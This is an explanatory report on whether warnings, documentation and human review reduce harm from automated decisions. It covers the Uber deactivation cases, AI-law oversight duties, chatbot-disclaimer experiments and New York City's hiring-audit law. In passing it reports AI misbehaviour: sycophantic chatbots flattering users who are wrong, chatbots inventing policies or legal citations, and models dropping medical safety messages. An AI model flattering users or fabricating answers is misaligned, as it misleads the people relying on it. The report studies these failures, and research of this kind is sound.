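# Do warnings, documentation and human review reduce harm from automated decisions?

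## Automated decisions, their failures and the measures meant to catch them

An automated decision system is software, from a fixed rule to an AI model, that makes a decision about a person or supplies the score or recommendation behind one. Employers, banks, insurers, welfare offices and platforms that assign work by app use such systems. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the case of three drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber deactivated for alleged fraud after its fraud-detection software flagged them. The messages informing the drivers gave no details of the alleged fraud, and Uber called its decision final. The drivers lost their income from the app, and a court later found no evidence that anyone at Uber had contacted them or heard their side.

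Organisations that use such software usually add one or more of three safeguards. A warning, or disclaimer, is a statement to the user or the affected person that the output may be wrong or that nobody should rely on it alone. It works only if the reader notices it, trusts the output less and checks the output against something else.

A documentation requirement obliges people to record how a team built, tested or used a system, or why someone took a particular decision. Developers who have to write this down may run a test they would otherwise have skipped and find a fault themselves. If they don't, the record may let a regulator, a journalist or a claimant's lawyer find it later and press for a change.

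A review checkpoint is a step at which a person must look at a system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer can override the output by making a different decision. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Whether review does more good than harm depends on both rates and on how often the system errs.

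### Kinds of failure

Automated decisions go wrong in different ways, and a measure that suits one kind of failure may be useless against another.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-case error | A mistake in one decision that a person with the file could see | A benefits system counts the wages of another claimant with the same name |
| Group-level error | A skew across many decisions that no single file reveals | A hiring tool scores women a little lower than equally qualified men |
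| Rule error | A wrong or unlawful rule that applies to everyone the system covers | A program treats seasonal workers as if they earned the same amount every month |
| Fluent but false text | Well-written output with no basis in fact | A shop's chatbot describes a refund policy that the shop does not have |
| Worsening after launch | Performance that falls as the world, or the users, change | A fraud model flags more and more honest customers as payment habits shift |

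Real cases often combine several kinds of failure. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted pupils' grades to their school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm applied to everyone, but it harmed disadvantaged students most. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A teacher looking at one pupil's file could see that the grade looked low, but could not see the pattern across pupils. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

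### What a study can measure

Evidence about a safeguard comes at four levels. The first is whether anyone carried it out, for example whether the notice appeared, the document exists or the reviewer opened the file. The second is whether people behaved differently, for instance by overriding the system more often. The third is whether decisions became more accurate. The fourth is whether harm fell, so that fewer people lost jobs or benefits they should have kept.

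Most studies stop at the first or second level, measuring behaviour or accuracy but not harm. Behaviour is easy to measure because software logs clicks and overrides automatically. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the correct answer, and in hiring or child protection they may not learn it for years, if ever. To measure harm, they have to follow people after the decision.

Figures on behaviour alone are hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, external auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have barely looked at the cases themselves, or the tool may usually have been right, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

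Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Experts are susceptible too. London police officers who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

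Some evidence on automation bias does reach the third level, because experimenters can plant wrong advice and know the right answer. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The EDPS reports that their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Training helps somewhat, especially if trainees see the system fail, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

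### What the law requires

Legislators in Europe and California have nonetheless put much of their trust in the review checkpoint.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. According to the law firm Covington (2025), an organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

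Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The oversight must be able to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's output and respond to anomalies. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds gaps in the article, including a lack of provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

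The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days before that date and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope (2026).

The main provisions of California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, ban relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers and require human verification where such a system assists the decision (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

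According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on the system must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill for the California Legislature says corroboration could come from managers' evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews. Requiring corroboration is more demanding than requiring only that a person look at the output, since a reviewer who sees only the system's own figures has little to check them against.

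Enforcement is lighter, with penalties of up to 500 dollars per violation and no right for workers to sue. Workers receive written notice only after the employer has used the system, which is too late to prevent a dismissal. The notice may still help them contest it.

### Telling real review from a formality

These rules would do little if approving a decision with a click counted as human review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what does count in the Uber drivers' case in April 2023. Uber argued that its deactivations were not solely automated. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision, under internal protocols that called for considering other facts as well. The lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court overturned its finding (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

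The judges ruled this way because Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*). They could find no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation. A fourth driver lost on the same point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. Under EU guidance, the reviewer must also have both the authority and the competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

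In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber is appealing. It says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, as Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*.

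The Amsterdam judges asked whether a person had really taken part, not whether the review improved the decisions. The fourth driver's interview proves that a conversation took place, but the decision could still have been wrong. The EDPS uses a stricter standard, calling oversight "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS offers these as working definitions and not as an interpretation of the law, so an organisation could presumably satisfy a court without meeting them.

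The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a practical means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, shows why the last condition matters. Staff could in theory have stopped a wrong debt notice, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many processed them without proper review.

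Employment offices in Poland used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a category, but heavy workloads, little training and some local managers who discouraged or forbade changes limited their freedom to do so.

### The dispute over human oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen insist that a person keeps discretion over the outcome, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot do what the policies ask of them. If he is right, the problem in the Polish and Australian cases was not just that review was done badly.

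Restricting solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. A right to request review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to exercise that right. Letting people override automated advice helps only if they can tell good advice from bad, and in most of the studies that Green cites they could not. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their overrides introduced further bias.

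None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" review. They suggest that reviewers should understand how the system reached its output, but explanations can lead to worse decisions. In an experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation helps explain these findings. She argued that an organisation installs a system because it does the job better than the staff, then asks the staff to check that it is doing the job well. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

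Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score, and relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors. It then upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

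Blame for a system's errors also passes down to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Defenders of human review reply that it works under the right conditions, but that organisations rarely provide them. The EDPS describes several ways to provide them. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's. A second person can check important decisions independently. Managers can plant test cases, as airports do when they insert fictitious threats into X-ray images and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. Some field evidence also supports review. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, a result that Green himself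 cites.

Corrêa and colleagues defend oversight partly because a person can answer for a decision in a way software cannot, and can take account of circumstances the system ignores. These reasons might hold even where oversight does not improve accuracy, though they are little help to someone whose benefits have stopped by mistake.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but much of its support consists of conditions for effective oversight rather than results. The EDPS illustrates these conditions mainly with failures in which one was missing, which gives some reason to think they are necessary but hardly any to think they are sufficient. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and says that how much is an open empirical question. The two sides are closest on rule errors and on systems that violate rights, and neither thinks a reviewer can make a system acceptable if it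 should not be in use at all.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Green proposes that legislators assume human review does not work until an agency shows otherwise. He also proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, the agency must justify the system in writing by showing that the use crosses no red line (he gives police facial recognition as an example), that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests.

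If people are to oversee the system, the agency would also have to test how well they do it. Laypeople would try the task in a laboratory first, then practitioners, and monitoring would continue after launch. In the second stage, the public or a body answerable to it would approve or reject the plan.

This is in effect a documentation requirement with a veto, which distinguishes it from a report that nobody has to act on. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a version of the second stage, in which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The first stage has less precedent. Some of the policies in Green's survey require agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance, but he found none that required testing the people who would oversee it.

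## Warnings shown to chatbot users

A warning is often the only safeguard on a chatbot, because nobody reviews an answer before the user reads it. The warning is usually a permanent line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A user who notices, understands and believes it still has to work out which answers to doubt, and needs a way to check them.

A fixed warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in twenty wrong. The same warning appears beside all twenty, so a user who takes it seriously has to check every answer or guess where the error is. Checking everything removes most of the reason for asking a chatbot. The wording of the answers is little help, since a false answer can be as fluent and confident as a correct one.

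*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning with or without that warning. The warning made no significant difference to how far they followed ChatGPT's advice.

The students may have overlooked such a familiar line. In a pilot study, *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer more conspicuous. Participants took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work. This suggests that visibility affects whether people stop to think, although slower answers are not necessarily more accurate.

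*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI to complete tasks. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which such studies tend to treat as one thing. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on the answer, but few measured doubt directly, so when a warning fails, it is hard to tell at which step it failed.

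General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. Spearing and colleagues found that a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not make them less influenced by specific false claims an AI had generated. More specific help worked better. When Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, the users caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources, presumably because sources make answers easier to check. Explanations, however, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

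### A disclaimer compared with stronger measures

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. They asked 400 online participants to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars shown in two sets of photographs, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was good and half was bad.

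A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might lack the full context. A third group saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. The remaining participants saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it implied.

The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the participant have to choose between them. For the jars, "followed" means the participant moved their estimate towards the advice by any amount, and "right" means the advice would have improved their first guess.

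| Form of the advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | LSAT: rejected right advice | Jars: followed wrong advice | Jars: rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong advice. Participants also rejected more right advice, but that increase was not statistically significant. The trade-off is much clearer for the jars, where the implicit answer significantly reduced how often participants followed right advice as well as wrong advice. They had to finish a calculation to find out what number the chatbot recommended, and some probably decided it wasn't worth the effort.

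The disclaimer was the only measure that moved both LSAT figures in the right direction. Bo and colleagues treat this as an improvement in judgment and not just in caution, but the evidence is fragile. Neither change was significant on its own. The ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice did rise significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The ratio did not improve significantly on the jar task. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the control group and any other group on either task.

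Participants could do little to act on a reminder to verify. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, and on their own they had answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may itself make people think harder. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot skips that step. The study was also too short, at four questions in about ten minutes, to show whether users stop reading a disclaimer once they are used to it, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

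### Warnings that reduced errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success when participants could check every recommendation by looking at a picture. The participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light, and everyone had to pass a practice round. Participants then judged 60 samples, each with an AI recommendation. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the AI, to show whether they had picked up its error.

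In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read beforehand that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". These students misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI erred, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct and 29% for those who were given no accuracy rate. The groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so the warning had no visible downside.

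Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors is better than stressing accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly. The group that read about errors did better than the uninformed group, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted trials. Uninformed students made more errors as the session went on, perhaps because people check an AI less and less when it is usually right.

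The second experiment used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 online participants, the error rate on the critical samples was about 17% with the message and 30% without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the rates were about 14% and 28%.

A third experiment, with 243 participants, repeated the second and added a group that never had AI help. This time the message made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32% of the critical samples wrong and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for people working alone. Once the AI was off, the rates were 15%, 24% and 6%. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which is the direct test of the warning, was not significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless count the result as protection, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the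 people who had worked alone, while the unwarned group still did.

The timing of the warnings may have mattered more to the better results than how specific they were. The message in the second experiment was hardly more specific than "can make mistakes", but participants read it on a separate screen before they began, whereas a line that is always on screen is easy to ignore.

The biggest difference is probably that these participants could easily check the AI's answers. They knew the rule and could apply it well without help, so they could resolve a doubt by glancing at the sample. A medical student cannot resolve a doubtful diagnosis that way, and most of the LSAT participants could not solve the question. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in many other respects. The third experiment also had the same message, timing and easy checking as the second, but the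 warning failed while the AI was on, so these conditions do not guarantee that a warning will work.

### Labels on flattering chatbots

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. A warning label can name this failure exactly, so sycophancy is a good test of whether more specific warnings work better.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. A control group saw no banner, while the other groups saw one of three banners above the chat. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to relationships and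 well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The Decoder reports that in an earlier study in *Science*, knowing that advice came from an AI also did not protect people from its influence. The two sycophancy labels lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The labels did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

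In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophancy labels affected perception only slightly more than one measure of influence. They reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. The margin of error allows for a reduction in that belief of up to about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible. The results for making amends are closer to zero.

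The researchers suggest that labels appeal to deliberate judgment, while flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the labels did not change. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A simpler possible explanation is that users needed to know whether they were wrong this time, and even a detailed label does not tell them. Similarly, when hiring and lending professionals knew that an AI could discriminate, they still followed it as much as they followed a fair one.

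Some warnings about influence work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that measured 1,500 participants' attitudes to a policy before and after they used a chatbot. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Such a disclosure alerts users to a motive behind the argument and gives them reason to doubt all of it. Users with an opinion of their own may then resist, but flattered users have little to resist because they hear what they already wanted to believe.

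### Warnings that backfire

A warning can also make matters worse. In the LSAT task, participants who saw uncertain words highlighted gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. The highlighted words were those the model had been unsure about choosing, not necessarily the false ones, and some participants may have assumed that unmarked text was correct. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, so the highlighting may have made them distrust the advice in general without helping them find the errors. The disclaimer did better, because people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

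Ibrahim and colleagues point out that labels might also increase reliance by giving users the impression that they understand how the system works. Blanchard and colleagues raise a related possibility from consumer research, where thinking about a seller's tactics sometimes makes the seller more credible. Users might similarly take a chatbot's warning that it may be wrong as a sign of honesty, though nobody has yet studied whether they do.

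A warning may also falsely reassure the organisation that issues it. Green made this criticism of the list of concerns that Wisconsin's judges receive with COMPAS scores, and it applies at least as well to a chatbot banner, which costs almost nothing to add. Many organisations also advertise their chatbots as reliable, which works against any doubt the disclaimer raises.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

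Chatbots' own answers have come to contain fewer warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and counted the answers that included an explicit statement that the system was not a qualified professional. For questions, the share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

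The decline is clear, but the exact figures have limitations. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, though it is arguably the most useful caution an answer can contain. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so the counts leave out any warning permanently displayed on a chatbot's website.

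The 2025 average for images does not fit the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The tests ended in April 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because even an accurate model cannot replace a doctor. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But one could argue that a more reliable system needs fewer warnings.

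The jar experiment gives this argument some support. Leaving the answer implicit made participants 28 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, but 24 points more likely to reject right advice. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 100 cases where it and the user disagree, leaving the answer implicit prevents 14 mistakes and causes 12. If the AI is wrong in only 10, it prevents about 3 and causes about 22. A warning that made people more cautious about all advice would also prevent fewer mistakes and cause more as the AI became more accurate.

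This calculation weights all mistakes equally, but in medicine one missed emergency may outweigh many needless doubts. It also doesn't cover warnings that help people tell good advice from bad, which would not have the same drawback.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well its users will do. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through clinical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who relied on their usual resources. Better models do not help much if users leave out symptoms or misread the reply, and a disclaimer is unlikely to fix either problem.

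Disclaimers rarely appeared where errors would be most dangerous. Across all years, they accompanied 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines and 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. They were more common for high-risk images than for low-risk ones, but the model is not necessarily likely to get a serious finding wrong.

Losing a generic disclaimer therefore probably matters less than the headline figures suggest, especially since a constant disclaimer made no difference in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues. A warning that appeared mainly when an answer was likely to be false would be more useful. This may be feasible, since Farquhar and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, found that invented answers cluster at the limits of a model's knowledge.

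### Harm outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measured harm outside the laboratory. Participants diagnosed an invented disease, estimated the contents of jars or said whether they should apologise, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. Single short sessions also cannot show how people respond to a warning they have seen many times. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They found no study that varied the subject matter to test whether people check high-risk answers more carefully.

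In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The option to check an answer does little to help customers who have no reason to doubt it.

Courts in several jurisdictions have also sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented, treating this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault of the tool. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI-invented citations. The database omits occasions when someone heeded a warning and caught the error, so it can't be used to measure how often warnings work. A company could measure this by showing a warning to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half lost money or missed something they were entitled to.

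## New York City's published bias audits for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a warning to job applicants and documentation from employers. It covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law relies mainly on bias audits, which look for group-level errors by comparing a system's results across groups defined by traits such as sex or race.

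An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not be employed by or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. AI developers who write documents about their own models do not have to meet a similar independence requirement.

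### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the calculation for women is:

28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

As a rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that may be unlawful even if unintended. In this example, the tool would have to select 32 women to reach 0.80.

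For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That can be a poor guide to what happens in practice, because an employer might interview only the top tenth of applicants.

Auditors must repeat the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, and some of these groups are tiny. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless ratios but also hides results for the smallest groups.

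An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.70 must publish that figure but does not have to repair the tool or stop using it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer also does not have to offer a human alternative. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but an applicant who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

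### How publication was meant to help

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how the law was supposed to reduce discrimination. Applicants would use the audit reports to decide where to apply. Employers would then want fairer tools, both to attract applicants and to avoid discrimination cases, and vendors would have a reason to supply them.

To see whether applicants could find the reports, the researchers had 155 students search for them in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, where they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

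The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants. Even so, trained searchers who knew what to look for often failed to find the information. Some employers had put it in a page footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements.

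Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also contained nothing about the recruiters who might assess an applicant instead, and those recruiters could be more biased than the software.

### Why a missing report is not a violation

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

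Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

The 373 employers without a report may therefore have broken the law or may have had no duty to publish. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, and others may have an audit they haven't published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

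Some employers may have misunderstood when the law applies. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if the tool's score outweighs everything else.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine is at most 500 dollars for a first violation and 1,500 dollars for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at 547,500 dollars a year. A published ratio below 0.80 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more, so a company's lawyers may prefer to risk the fine.

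Such withholding could explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. But some employers do publish low ratios. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. The two results are closer than they look, because the 53% includes every audit with even one low ratio, and an audit can contain more than twenty ratios.

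### The state audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises it in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

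These potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for the consultancy DCI. DCI sells such audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison is good evidence that the city checked badly, but it can't show how many other employers should have published one and didn't.

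DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to 311, the city's helpline, never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP also had a workbook for investigations and access to experts in the city's technology office, but made little use of either.

Fixing the helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint and rarely did.

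DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better, check published audits more closely and make more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

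The agency cited limited resources, which may be fair, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is less persuasive because the agency waited for complaints, and the city's helpline was misdirecting them.

The council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI systems they use, a practice that another state audit criticised, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

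### Did disclosure work indirectly?

A defender of the law could reply that the audits have more important readers than applicants. Advocates and lawyers can use a report that means nothing to a job seeker, and vendors may improve a tool because they know the results will be public.

The Comptroller's audit gives this argument some support. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the published reports, state auditors used the researchers' lists to check the city's work, and the city promised to do better. This scrutiny would have been much harder without publication, but companies that had published nothing escaped it.

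Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether this change made hiring fairer depends on how the company now chooses between applicants, which nobody measured.

If publication had pushed vendors to improve their tools, ratios might have risen from one yearly audit to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, it was also hard to tell whether a vendor had changed its tool.

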